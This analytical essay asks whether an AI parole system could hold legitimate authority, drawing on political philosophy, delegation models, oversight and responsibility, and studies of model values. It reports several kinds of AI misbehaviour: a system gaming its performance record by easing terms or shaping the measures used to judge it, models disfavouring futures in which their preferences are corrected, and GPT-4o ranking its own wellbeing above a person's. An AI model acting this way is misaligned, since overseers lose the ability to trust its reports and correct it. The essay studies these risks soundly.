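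Refusing to release a prisoner because he attacked a guard in March meets the requirement, since anyone can judge whether this is a good reason. Suppose instead that the system refuses because of a faint pattern, spread across thousands of details in his file, that nobody can put into words. The pattern may predict crime very well, but citizens cannot tell whether they would accept it as a reason to keep someone in prison.

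Rost distinguishes two causes of this problem. A system is opaque if people lack the tools to see how it reasons, or if its developer keeps the method secret, as the developer of COMPAS did. Its reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even when they could inspect all of it. A judge's 200-page opinion is neither, because a determined reader can understand it. The parole system is probably only opaque, and better research or a disclosure law might fix that.

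Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on institutions treating citizens as equals in ways those citizens can recognize. Suppose two cellmates with the same offense, record and certificates apply for release in the same week, and an AI system frees only one of them. The system may have given both men's interests equal weight and found a real difference between them, but the man who stays has no way to know this. On Christiano's view, the state owes him a way to know it, even if the decision was right.

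Many human boards would do no better, since they can refuse one of the two cellmates and give a single standard sentence as the reason. But a legislature could order a board to explain why it treated the two differently, and it could order the developers to build a system that did the same. Rawls and Christiano therefore set conditions that some AI systems might meet. A system that gave its real reasons in plain language would satisfy much of what both ask.

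### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the parole system its best chance of counting as legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asked whether anything could justify subjecting one's own will to another's. He answered that authority is a service to the people under it.

The core of Raz's theory is the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out. The normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B would probably comply better with the reasons B already has by accepting A's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member may have no opinion about slides,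 but she wants the club to run well, and obeying the board serves that aim better than making up her own rules.

Raz adds further conditions (Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). The authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to its subjects. The independence condition also requires that, on the matter in question, it be more important for people to conform to those reasons than to decide for themselves. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he does, but he should still choose them himself. Where the conditions hold, a directive replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account, so the yacht club member doesn't reconsider the question of slides every weekend.

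These conditions don't require an authority to be human, to win an election or to care about anybody. The parole system, for example, might order a released man who has gone back to drinking three times to keep out of bars. He has good reason to stay sober, and he may manage it better by obeying the order than by judging each evening whether one beer would hurt. The system could then have authority over him in this matter. It would have no authority over whom he married, however good its advice, because of the independence condition.

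The theory fits a refusal of parole less well. Guards and walls keep the prisoner in his cell, so he isn't following a directive. A defender of Raz can say that the prisoner has a duty not to endanger others and is a poor judge of his own case, so he does better by accepting the decision. That is plausible if he really is dangerous, but much weaker if he is harmless. Raz also thought that a government could have authority over some people and matters but not others. An expert pharmacologist might not be bound by its rules on the safety of drugs, because she would do as well without them. The system might therefore have authority over the officials who carry out its decisions, and over many released prisoners, but not over everyone it keeps in prison.

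Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's thesis gives authority to the wrong people. A client might do better by following every instruction from an excellent financial adviser, but the adviser cannot demand obedience, and the client owes him no apology for ignoring the advice. Raz answers that having the power to impose a duty on someone is different from having a right to rule her. If this reply works, people might have a duty to follow the parole system's directives even though it had no right to decide for them. Authority here means having that right, so the reply would only partly help the case for the system.

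Christiano adapts a well-known story to make a similar point. George hates the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will run it worse than anyone else. Obeying them is the best way for him to act on his own reasons, so Raz's thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which is absurd. Nathan Adams proposes to repair the theory by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to recognize the responsibility that comes with giving orders. This excludes the Nazis, but it may also exclude AI systems, if they can be reliable without being able to take responsibility.

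*Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. Two governments might issue equally good laws, one after an election and the other after a coup. Most people would think this difference matters, but the thesis by itself gives it no weight.

### Whether a good record would suffice

Raz wrote that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects". This seems to give AI systems a simple route to authority, since a good record is the obvious way for people to know. Kirby finds other passages in Raz's work which suggest that an authority can be legitimate even over people who don't believe it is, and he argues that Raz has to choose. If Raz keeps the requirement that legitimacy be knowable, people who obey still rely on their own judgment about whom to obey. If he drops it, a government could have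 authority over citizens who are mistaken about what is good for them. A prisoner with sound reasons to doubt the parole system would want Raz to keep the requirement.

A parole record still doesn't show what the refused prisoners would have done, but a state could partly find out by experiment. Suppose the system refuses parole to 1,000 people, and the state releases 100 of them, chosen at random. If 30 of the 100 commit new crimes, we can estimate that about 300 of the 1,000 would have done so, and that the system refused parole to about 700 people who would not have reoffended.

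The experiment measures the system's accuracy, but whether the record is good depends on how much the freedom of 700 people should count against the suffering of 300 people's victims. Placani raises this kind of difficulty for Raz's theory as a whole. People may be unable to tell whether an authority helps them follow reason when what reason requires is vague, or when they cannot compare the value of better decisions with the value of deciding for themselves.

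Someone also has to make sure that a system's record reflects its actual performance. An AI system that set the terms of parole could reduce its recorded failures by making those terms easier to satisfy. Rost expects a far more capable system to be able to anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it, and perhaps to be the only party that understands whether those measures are still meaningful. So a good record could support a system's authority where people agree on what success is and can measure it without the system's help, but parole only partly meets these conditions.

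### Rule by the competent

Jason Brennan defends rule by the competent, or epistocracy, in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high. Nobody should go to prison because a jury ignored the evidence or tossed a coin, and he thinks ignorant voters wrong the people they govern in much the same way.

Brennan argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others. He avoids Estlund's fallacy because he doesn't claim that knowledge gives anyone authority. His argument gives a prisoner strong grounds to object to a parole board that does no better than chance. If the board has no right to judge him, its members can't defend their position by pointing out that they are human. But disqualifying the board doesn't give the AI system authority over him, because the state could train the members properly or replace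 them with other people.

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by an AI system that is more likely than any human to make correct decisions. This is perhaps because critics often fear that educated rulers would favor their own class, and an AI system doesn't belong to one. Donahue still rejects epistocracy in every form, because it would leave peoples, as opposed to individuals, too little opportunity for moral achievement. Citizens who abolish a cruel punishment after arguing about it for thirty years have accomplished something together. They would not have done so if a machine had abolished it on the first day, although prisoners would have suffered less. The objection is strong against a system that sets a society's goals, but weak against one that decides individual parole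 cases. Even in the first case, the prisoners might not think the achievement justified the delay.

Democracies already give power to experts in central banks and courts. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and in many countries unelected judges can strike down laws. If these institutions are legitimate, legitimate authority does not require people to elect everyone who governs them or to understand all of their reasoning.

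These examples weaken Lazar's doubts about who may govern. If the public can hand interest rates to a committee through its legislature, we need a further reason why it can't hand parole decisions to a machine. But the examples don't support giving power to a decider that no one reviews. Central bankers publish their minutes and testify before legislators, whose own economists can check whether inflation is on target. Politicians can also replace central bankers when their terms end. Paul Tucker, a former central banker, would allow such delegation only with clear and limited mandates. Higher courts can reverse most judges, and a constitutional amendment may override even a highest court. An AI system's mandate would need conditions of its own, but the parole law as drafted doesn't include even the ones that already apply to central bankers and judges.

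### When people cannot follow their rulers

Rost argues in his April 2026 paper that these theories all assume rulers and ruled have roughly the same kind of mind, an assumption nobody had needed to state. He calls it cognitive comparability. For Rawls, citizens must be able to follow a justification; for Pettit, they must be able to notice arbitrary interference; and for Raz, they must be able to judge an authority's record.

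To test the assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a small role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Its constitution lets people suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate lapses unless they renew it. He also supposes the system honestly tries to do its job. It still fails four of his six criteria, for structural reasons that would remain however engineers built it.

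| Criterion | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest what it does? | Structural failure that calls for new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
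| Resilience | Can government continue if it breaks down? | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face sanctions? | Failure that technical progress might remove |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Failure that technical progress might remove |

Subsidiarity is the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them effectively. It fails here because an AI system that does well tends to be given more power. A legislature pleased with a system's parole decisions might give it bail as well, and then sentencing. Lawmakers would approve each step by an ordinary vote, but after a few years criminal judges might have little left to decide, even though nobody had voted for that outcome.

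Critics may say that Rost's result was inevitable, since he defines the system as having abilities far beyond human ones and then finds that people cannot oversee it. He answers that not every institution fails his criteria. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while the European Commission, which nobody elects directly, leaves some domination in place despite many checks. These cases show that the criteria can distinguish between institutions, but the system's failure on legitimacy still depends heavily on the assumption that its reasoning would be incomprehensible. Rost concedes that if the reasoning were merely opaque, the problem would become technical.

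A decision can be hard to reach but easy to check. A system might search 10,000 pages and find the one laboratory report that clears a prisoner, which anyone could then read. Rost thinks a system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people could follow, but this one would not. This reply to Rost works for facts but much less well for judgments about how much mercy a man deserves, because no document can settle them.

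Rost's conclusion is about superintelligent authority. The parole system's flaws are simpler, and a legislature could fix several of them by giving an official the power to overrule the system and the staff to use that power well.

### Who may write an AI system's values

Someone has to choose an AI system's values, even good ones, and at present companies do most of the choosing. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) examines an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He credits it with making the model's general principles public, so that people can argue about them, but finds that it does much less to explain particular decisions. He also finds that it does not connect the model to a political community, because a company wrote it for humanity at large and no community adopted it as its own. Anthropic has since rewritten the document extensively but is still its author.

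Abiri compares it with Facebook's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. In a later article, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), he argues that such imitations of public institutions can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable, but cannot explain why the company should have that power. Social media platforms gave millions of people new ways to speak, but the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, though his point parallels Lazar's distinction between how power is exercised and who exercises it.

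Abiri proposes that the public write the constitution. A government would first teach people about AI and what such a document does. It would then collect proposals through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives would draft the text in private, so they could bargain candidly, and the public would debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum. The law would require developers to train every advanced model used in the country on this constitution, or give them strong incentives to do so. Public bodies that Abiri calls AI courts would decide how its principles apply to concrete cases, and developers would also use those rulings in training.

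AI courts would help with the objection that writing a value down doesn't settle its priority over other values. For example, a public ruling on whether ten good years outweigh a violent crime at nineteen would settle one such priority. Abiri's process also requires more than consultation, which Lazar considers insufficient as long as a company makes the final decision. Rost cites research in which constitutions from public deliberation guided models as effectively as expert-designed ones, which is some evidence that the process could work technically.

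Public authorship would help most with the "who" test. It wouldn't guarantee good values, because a frightened majority might vote for a constitution under which hardly anyone got parole. It also wouldn't make individual decisions easier to understand. Abiri himself doubts that AI can take part in the public argument through which a democracy justifies its laws. Developers might also leave small countries rather than train a separate model for them.

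A state that bought its parole system from a company could write its own rules on mercy and risk, but the underlying model would still have the values its developer gave it. Most American states do not let people vote while they are in prison for a felony, so even if the public wrote those values too, the prisoners the system judged would have no vote on them unless the process made an exception.

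## What a legitimate delegation of power to an AI system would require

A legislature would want to know whether giving parole decisions to an AI system is useful before asking whether it has the right to do so. The usefulness isn't obvious if the system's values differ from the legislature's. Economists have studied the same problem between people since Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation*, a working paper from about 1980, and their standard model gives exact answers.

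### When it pays to delegate to someone with different values

In the model, the right decision in each case is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Only the agent can see the number. The principal wants the decision to match it, but the agent always prefers a decision that is higher by a fixed amount, *b*. The principal's loss is the square of the error.

For parole, the number could be the length of a prisoner's supervision after release, from 0 (none) to 1 (ten years). The ideal period for a system with *b* = 0.2 would be two years longer than the legislature's in every case.

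A legislature that couldn't see the cases would do best to order five years for everyone, with an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If it let the system decide freely, every decision would be too high by *b*, so the loss would be *b*². With *b* = 0.2 this is 0.040, less than half as much. An agent that always errs in the same direction can still be worth using, because it knows things about each case that the principal doesn't.

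A ceiling on the agent's choices improves the result. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that for *b* up to one half, the best rule lets the agent choose anything up to 1 − *b*. With *b* = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8, or eight years. The agent reaches it whenever the right number is 0.6 or more. In those cases the right number averages 0.8, so the ceiling is correct on average. The loss falls to *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, or 0.029.

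With *b* = 0.4, full delegation gives a loss of 0.160, almost twice the loss from deciding without information. A ceiling of six years reduces the loss to 0.075, so limited delegation is still slightly better than none. At *b* = 0.5 this advantage disappears, and for any larger difference a fixed decision is best.

In practice nobody will know *b* exactly. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, so the system either shares the legislature's values or favors six extra years for everyone. Full delegation then produces a loss of either 0 or 0.36, an average of 0.18. A ceiling of about 0.59 reduces the average loss to 0.057. A biased system would order the maximum every time, for a loss of 0.091, which is only a little more than the loss from deciding without the system's information. An unbiased system would still make good use of what it knows, and the loss would be just 0.024.

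| Agent's bias | Deciding blind | Full delegation | Delegation with the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0 or 0.6, equally likely | 0.083 | 0.180 | 0.057 |

The legislature may not know how common each kind of case is either. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. The best rule always allows a low default decision and forbids everything just above it. Sometimes it also allows a range of higher decisions, with limits drawn at random. An agent that wants slightly more than the default must either accept the default or go much higher, so it goes higher only when the case is strong. Even a cruder lottery helps. With *b* = 0.5, the best rule without chance has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Fixing the decision at 0.25 one time in three, and otherwise letting the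 agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1, lowers this loss to about 0.19. But the state would have trouble justifying such a lottery to two prisoners with identical files who received different terms because it drew different limits for them.

In the model, a cautious legislature that keeps the decision for itself and uses the system only as an adviser often does worse than one that delegates the decision. An adviser that wants longer supervision has a reason to exaggerate, and the legislature knows it. With *b* = 0.2 and a single message, the adviser can credibly report only whether the right number is above or below 0.1. The legislature would respond with 0.55 or 0.05, the averages of those two ranges. When the right number is exactly 0.1, the adviser wants 0.3, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to lie. The average loss is 0.061, compared with 0.040 under full delegation.

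Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask the agent for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto also usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. This challenges the view that a human veto makes delegation to an AI system safe without any drawback.

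These results assume that the adviser slants its reports whenever that serves its interests, but people do so less than theory predicts. In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) had volunteers play managers and better-informed workers who chose among three projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance that their interests agree is above 70 percent, two if it is between about 52 and 70 percent, and otherwise one. The managers did restrict workers more tightly as agreement became less likely. But they often kept the decision and listened to the workers' advice, and the workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. If an AI system reported the facts honestly even when its goals differed from the state's, much less information would be lost in its advice, and there would be less reason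 to let the system decide.

The model also assumes that limits hold. An eight-year ceiling does nothing if the system can declare a violation in the eighth year and restart the count. The model counts only the principal's losses, so it leaves out the man under supervision. A general occupying a foreign country could use the same formulas to decide how much to leave to a local governor, and the calculation would give neither of them any right to rule.

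### A valid grant and a bounded task

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed conditions that would make a delegation legitimate as well as useful. Together, these conditions require a valid grant of power, a limited task, reasons for decisions, a way to contest them, monitoring, the ability to revoke the power, and a person who is accountable for the result.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, finds precedents for most of these in American administrative law, which controls government agencies. An agency usually knows more about its subject than the legislators who created it or the judges who review it, and it may drift from its original purpose. Caputo writes about AI systems that would help govern AI, for instance by setting the thresholds that trigger safety tests, but a parole system would present the same problems.

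A valid grant matters because nobody can give away a power they don't have. *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) discusses the principle that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. The principle is worth stating because power can pass to a system without anyone choosing to delegate it. For example, some of Louisiana's board members were treating the TIGER score as decisive years before lawmakers made it so.

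Caputo notes that Congress must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. If a state applied the same standard to parole, it could give the decision to an AI system by passing a law that openly did so, but not by buying "decision support" software and gradually coming to do whatever it recommended.

The task also needs bounds, or nobody can tell when the agent has exceeded its power. American law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle", but courts have accepted principles as vague as regulating "in the public interest", so the requirement offers limited protection. An official with some common sense may be able to work with such a vague instruction, but a system can serve even a precise one badly, as with the 40 releases in every 100. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might be closed to delegation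 or need close human direction. Moor's ban on computers choosing our basic goals is a similar limit.

The model's ceiling is also a bound, and it restricts the agent only in the direction in which the principal fears error. Louisiana uses its risk score to rule out parole but never to grant it, which makes sense if lawmakers mostly fear releasing the wrong person. A state more worried about needless imprisonment could set the opposite bound, letting an AI system grant release on its own but sending every case it would refuse to a human board.

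### Reasons and a way to contest them

People need to know the reasons for a decision to find mistakes in it, and courts can check reasons even on subjects they understand poorly. In *State Farm* (1983), one of the cases Caputo cites, a federal agency had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts after learning that carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the agency had not considered requiring only airbags, an omission the justices could notice without knowing how an airbag works.

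Agencies must also give their true reasons, not a plausible justification written afterwards, which a language model could easily produce. Caputo hopes that research into models' inner workings, and monitoring of the reasoning they write out before answering, could eventually give courts better evidence of real reasons than they get from human agencies. Rost points out that current methods for examining large models extract individual features but do not explain decisions. Until they do, courts may have to test a cited reason by removing it from the case file and running the model again to see whether the decision changes.

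Contestability gives the prisoner a way to use those reasons. He may know that another man started the fight in his file, or that the prison canceled the class he failed to finish. Caputo similarly argues that agencies' public hearings bring in knowledge that experts lack. Contestability also has value beyond accuracy, because a prisoner who cannot challenge the system is dominated even when it treats him well.

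A complaint has to reach someone who will believe that the machine could be wrong. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave a patient in Texas a fatal overdose after the operator corrected a mistyped command. The program was not designed to handle the correction. Kuflik recounts that when the patient cried out in agony, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him.

That person must also be required to act on a sound complaint. If enough national parliaments in the European Union object that a proposed law should be left to them, the European Commission must reconsider it, but may then keep it unchanged. In 2012, according to Rost, twelve parliaments objected to a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew it, but cited a lack of support among the member states' governments. A prisoner needs more than reconsideration. If he shows that the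 fight in his file was someone else's, whoever hears the complaint should have to correct the decision.

### What people cannot responsibly give up

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik made the classic case for monitoring computers that hold authority and being able to revoke it. He asked at what point handing decisions to computers stops being a rational transfer of authority and becomes an abdication.

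Kuflik began by distinguishing six meanings of "responsible". A hurricane is responsible for felling a tree because it caused the fall, and the heart is responsible for pumping blood because that is its function. Computers can be responsible in both ways. A morally accountable agent must also be able to give reasons, weigh other people's reasons and make amends. Kuflik thought it would be a mistake to rule out in advance that a machine could do this. But he did not think his conclusion depended on whether one could, because he was asking what responsibility people must keep when they delegate.

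He argued that people must keep what he called oversight responsibility, the job of reviewing the computer's performance and stepping in when it fails. If an autopilot flies better than people do, a pilot shouldn't take over just because he thinks he can save 5 percent on fuel. But if the plane is heading straight for a mountain, he should take over, however good the autopilot's average record is. People should therefore often keep the power to override a computer in specified emergencies, even if they would make things worse by overriding it at other times.

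Kuflik allowed that in rare cases people might give up even the emergency override, but they can never reasonably give up the power to review the whole arrangement from time to time and end it. If people are competent to judge that a system deserves a task, they are competent to judge later whether it still does. Patients, for example, follow medical advice they couldn't have worked out themselves, but they find another doctor if theirs turns up drunk.

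This distinction partly answers the worry about vetoes. A legislature that reviews parole decisions once a year doesn't give the system the same reason to tailor each proposal to a reviewer. A yearly review protects the public and the legislature, but it does little for a man whom the system wrongly refuses in January, who needs his own appeal. Kuflik's minimum is therefore too low for parole, although it may be enough for a system that schedules trains.

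Kuflik saw his view as compatible with Moor's because, although Moor described cars that no human may override, he also wanted people to keep questioning a computer's role. A state could question that role while forbidding drivers to touch the wheel, as long as it could still take the cars off the road.

Monitoring has to include people who can notice what the designers left out. On October 5, 1960, an American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. Reviewers who only checked whether the computer had followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

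Making a delegation of power revocable takes practical preparation as well as a legal clause. The Roman Republic gave dictators almost unlimited power in an emergency, for at most six months. In the best-known case, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, ended the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost uses the example to show that such limits depended on more than the legal term, since a dictator who refused to leave would have faced a community that expected him to go and could punish him for staying.

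An AI system's mandate could also expire unless the legislature renewed it. But if the state had closed its parole board ten years earlier, it might have nobody left who knew how to run a hearing, and legislators would renew the mandate because they had no alternative. Kuflik warned that people magnify their own fallibility when they rely on computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind the programs. The state could keep a human board to hear, say, one case in twenty, chosen at random. That would preserve the skill and give the state human decisions to compare with the system's.

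### The responsibility gap

The remaining condition is that a person must answer for the result. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make it hard to find such a person. We usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote and that its operator cannot foresee. Nobody then has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot take it either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

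In a thesis on harms caused by autonomous systems, Porter examines four conditions for moral responsibility: the capacity to act as a moral agent, a causal role in the result, control, and knowledge. The parole system's developers would meet the first two, but they would have little control over a particular refusal and would never have heard of the prisoner.

One reply is that the problem is older than learning machines and has known remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Helen Nissenbaum's work in the 1990s on the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a large program that it is hard to say whose fault an error is, and people are tempted to blame the computer. For software with a great impact on people's lives, she recommended strict liability, under which the producer pays for harm even if nobody can prove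 fault. This would get a wrongly held prisoner some money but no explanation of why he spent two more years in prison, and Nissenbaum wanted to keep accountability separate from the duty to pay compensation.

Kuflik, like Sparrow, holds the people who design and rely on a system responsible, even if the program later rewrites itself. A man who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but he is still responsible for the bite. This reasoning settles who is responsible when somebody was careless. But if the developers and the legislature took proper care and the system still made a terrible mistake, there may be nobody to blame.

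In medicine too, a careful surgeon can lose a patient, and she still owes the family an explanation. This suggests it is better to decide in advance who must answer for any harm than to search for a culprit afterwards. A ship's captain answers for running aground even if he was asleep at the time, because he chose who kept watch and gave them their orders. An official could accept responsibility for an AI parole system on similar terms, provided she could examine any case, correct it and suspend the system. Without those powers, she would meet Porter's conditions no better than the developers do.

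Making the AI system a legal person may not fill the gap. On October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and parole is a decision about freedom.

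Company law gives his warning some support. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, however much harm their company does, and the owner of an AI system could similarly leave its debts to a legal person with almost no money. Salib and Goldstein, who would let AI systems own property and be sued, could answer that victims gain from having another party to sue. That is true as long as the people behind the system remain liable too. The philosopher John Ladd, also discussed in the encyclopedia entry, held that one person's responsibility doesn't cancel anyone else's, and a law on AI personhood could adopt that rule explicitly.

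### A reviewer who always approves

Some laws require a human to make certain decisions, and a state can comply by having an official sign whatever the AI system proposes. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. An official who approves all 1,000 of the system's proposals in a year has the formal authority, but the system may have all the real authority.

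A careful reviewer would approve all 1,000 proposals if they were all sound, so the approvals alone don't prove that she isn't checking them. The state can test this by adding 20 proposals with deliberate mistakes, such as a refusal based on a fight that the file attributes to someone else. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons among the real bags. If the reviewer catches none of the 20, she is approving proposals without checking them. If she catches 18, she is monitoring the system, and her approvals are good evidence that the other proposals contain few mistakes of that kind.

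Working conditions and software design can lead human overseers to defer to an AI system, so it would be unfair to blame laziness. Kuflik observed that operators who only intervene in rare emergencies may become too inattentive to intervene well. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that software can create between people and the harm they do through it. An official who has three minutes for each file and must explain every disagreement with the system to her supervisor will learn to agree with it.

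An official who only signs an AI system's decisions meets almost none of the conditions for legitimate delegation. The legislature gave the power to her, so its grant doesn't cover the system that makes the decisions. She doesn't keep the system within its bounds, and she signs its reasons without checking them. A prisoner who appeals to her will get the same answer. Her role does make the delegation a little easier to revoke, because the state still has an office that could take the decisions back, though she may no longer know how to make them.

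If a prisoner asks the official who signed the decision why he is still in prison, she can only read him what the AI system wrote. Her name may make it look as if someone answers for the decision, but if the refusal to release him causes a scandal, the state can dismiss her and keep the system. The prisoner would be better off if the law openly named the system as the decision-maker, because he would then know what to challenge.

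## What is known about the values of current AI systems

In the economists' model, whether to delegate depended on *b*, the gap between the legislature's values and the system's. Researchers can't observe *b* directly for a language model, so they infer what models value from the choices they make, from how training changes those choices, and from a few occasions when models did real damage. They have found fairly steady preferences, many recognizably human and some disturbing. They know much less about what would guide a model that nobody was checking, as would happen under the parole law.

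A language model clearly hasn't lived a human life, but we don't yet know whether the values it can describe influence its behavior, whether it pursues the wrong goals, or whether it has values at all.

### Preferences inferred from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed each model pairs of these descriptions and asked which state it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent.

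A model that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* has no consistent ranking of the three. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues turned the answers into numbers by giving each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability that a model prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 is then Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50 percent. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately.

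This consistency is fairly good evidence that a model's answers are not just noise. It doesn't show that the model cares about anything, because a model that had merely learned how a typical person ranks outcomes would be just as consistent. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the rankings from the models' internal activity, but a model would need some internal record of a ranking even to describe it. Their best evidence that the rankings guide anything is that, when asked open questions such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. These were still only stated choices, which are weak evidence of how a model would act.

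Some of the rankings were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may answer no when asked directly whether it prefers one country's people to another's, so a legislature that only interviewed an AI parole system about its values could get a misleading answer. However, larger models assigned lower rankings than smaller models did to outcomes that would give them coercive power.

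The ten-to-one exchange rate does not show how strongly a model prefers Japanese lives to American ones. Mazeika and colleagues represent the value of *N* lives as *a* ln *N* + *c*, where *a* measures how much numbers matter and *c* depends on the country. If *a* is the same for both countries, a ten-to-one rate means that their values of *c* differ by 2.3*a*. Suppose the standard deviation of each value is 1. With *a* = 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life about 95 percent of the time. With *a* = 0.1, it would do so only 56 percent of the time, though the exchange rate would still be ten to one. The second model would also choose ten American lives over one American life only 56 percent of the time. Its main fault would be that the number of lives hardly affects its choices, which would need a different remedy from a bias against Americans.

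Critics of such experiments also suspect that the preferences come from the wording of the question. A model that treats all lives as equal can't give that answer if it may only choose "A" or "B". If some irrelevant feature of the text then makes it choose one option more often, the method records a preference. Swapping the options corrects for their order, but the model still can't give a third answer. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that test results can change with the arrangement of the answers, or between multiple-choice and open questions. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, rewording also changed models' questionnaire answers much more than their choices in concrete situations. An abstract choice between nationalities is closer to the questionnaire, so GPT-4o's exchange rates are weak evidence of how it would treat an actual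 American.

The rankings also grew more alike as models grew larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train the models on much the same text. A state that bought parole systems from three companies to imitate a three-person panel might therefore get less disagreement than it wanted. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This is an unwelcome trait in a system whose mandate a legislature wants to be able to revise, though it doesn't show that models resist correction.

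But the rankings can change. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they modeled on U.S. census data. This reduced the model's political bias, even in situations the training had not covered. So people can deliberately shape at least some of a model's preferences, as defenders of stated and learned values would expect.

### How models answer moral dilemmas

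To test whether models share human values, researchers have to ask people the same questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans. They asked several language models either to give advice on the same dilemmas or to answer as a person would. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, and others set the best overall result against a moral rule.

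Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than the people. This is weak evidence of good values, because a model loses nothing when it advises someone to give up money. The models had also picked up omission bias, the human tendency to prefer doing nothing to doing something, and showed it more strongly than people do.

A second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again, along with another bias that people did not have. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was rephrased so that "no" recommended the opposite action. If a parole system had this bias, the wording of the form could decide a case, because the system would lean toward keeping a man in prison when asked whether to release him, and toward releasing him when asked whether to keep him there. The omission bias would probably favor refusing parole, because leaving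 a prisoner where he is feels like doing nothing, even though it could mean two more years in a cell for him.

This result is more damaging than an unpopular opinion would be, because nobody can defend a decision that depends on where the word "not" appears. If a parole board member thinks violent offenders should serve their full sentences, a prisoner's lawyer can at least argue against that view. PsyPost, a psychology news site, quotes Maier's advice not to rely uncritically on language models, whose answers can seem compelling on the surface.

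Cheung and colleagues tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which are several generations old, and newer models may have lost these biases. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) examined more recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude and describes their judgments as sensitive to context, which is desirable if the context is morally relevant. A state using such a system for parole decisions could check for the biases by putting every case to it in both forms and sending any case with conflicting answers to a human board.

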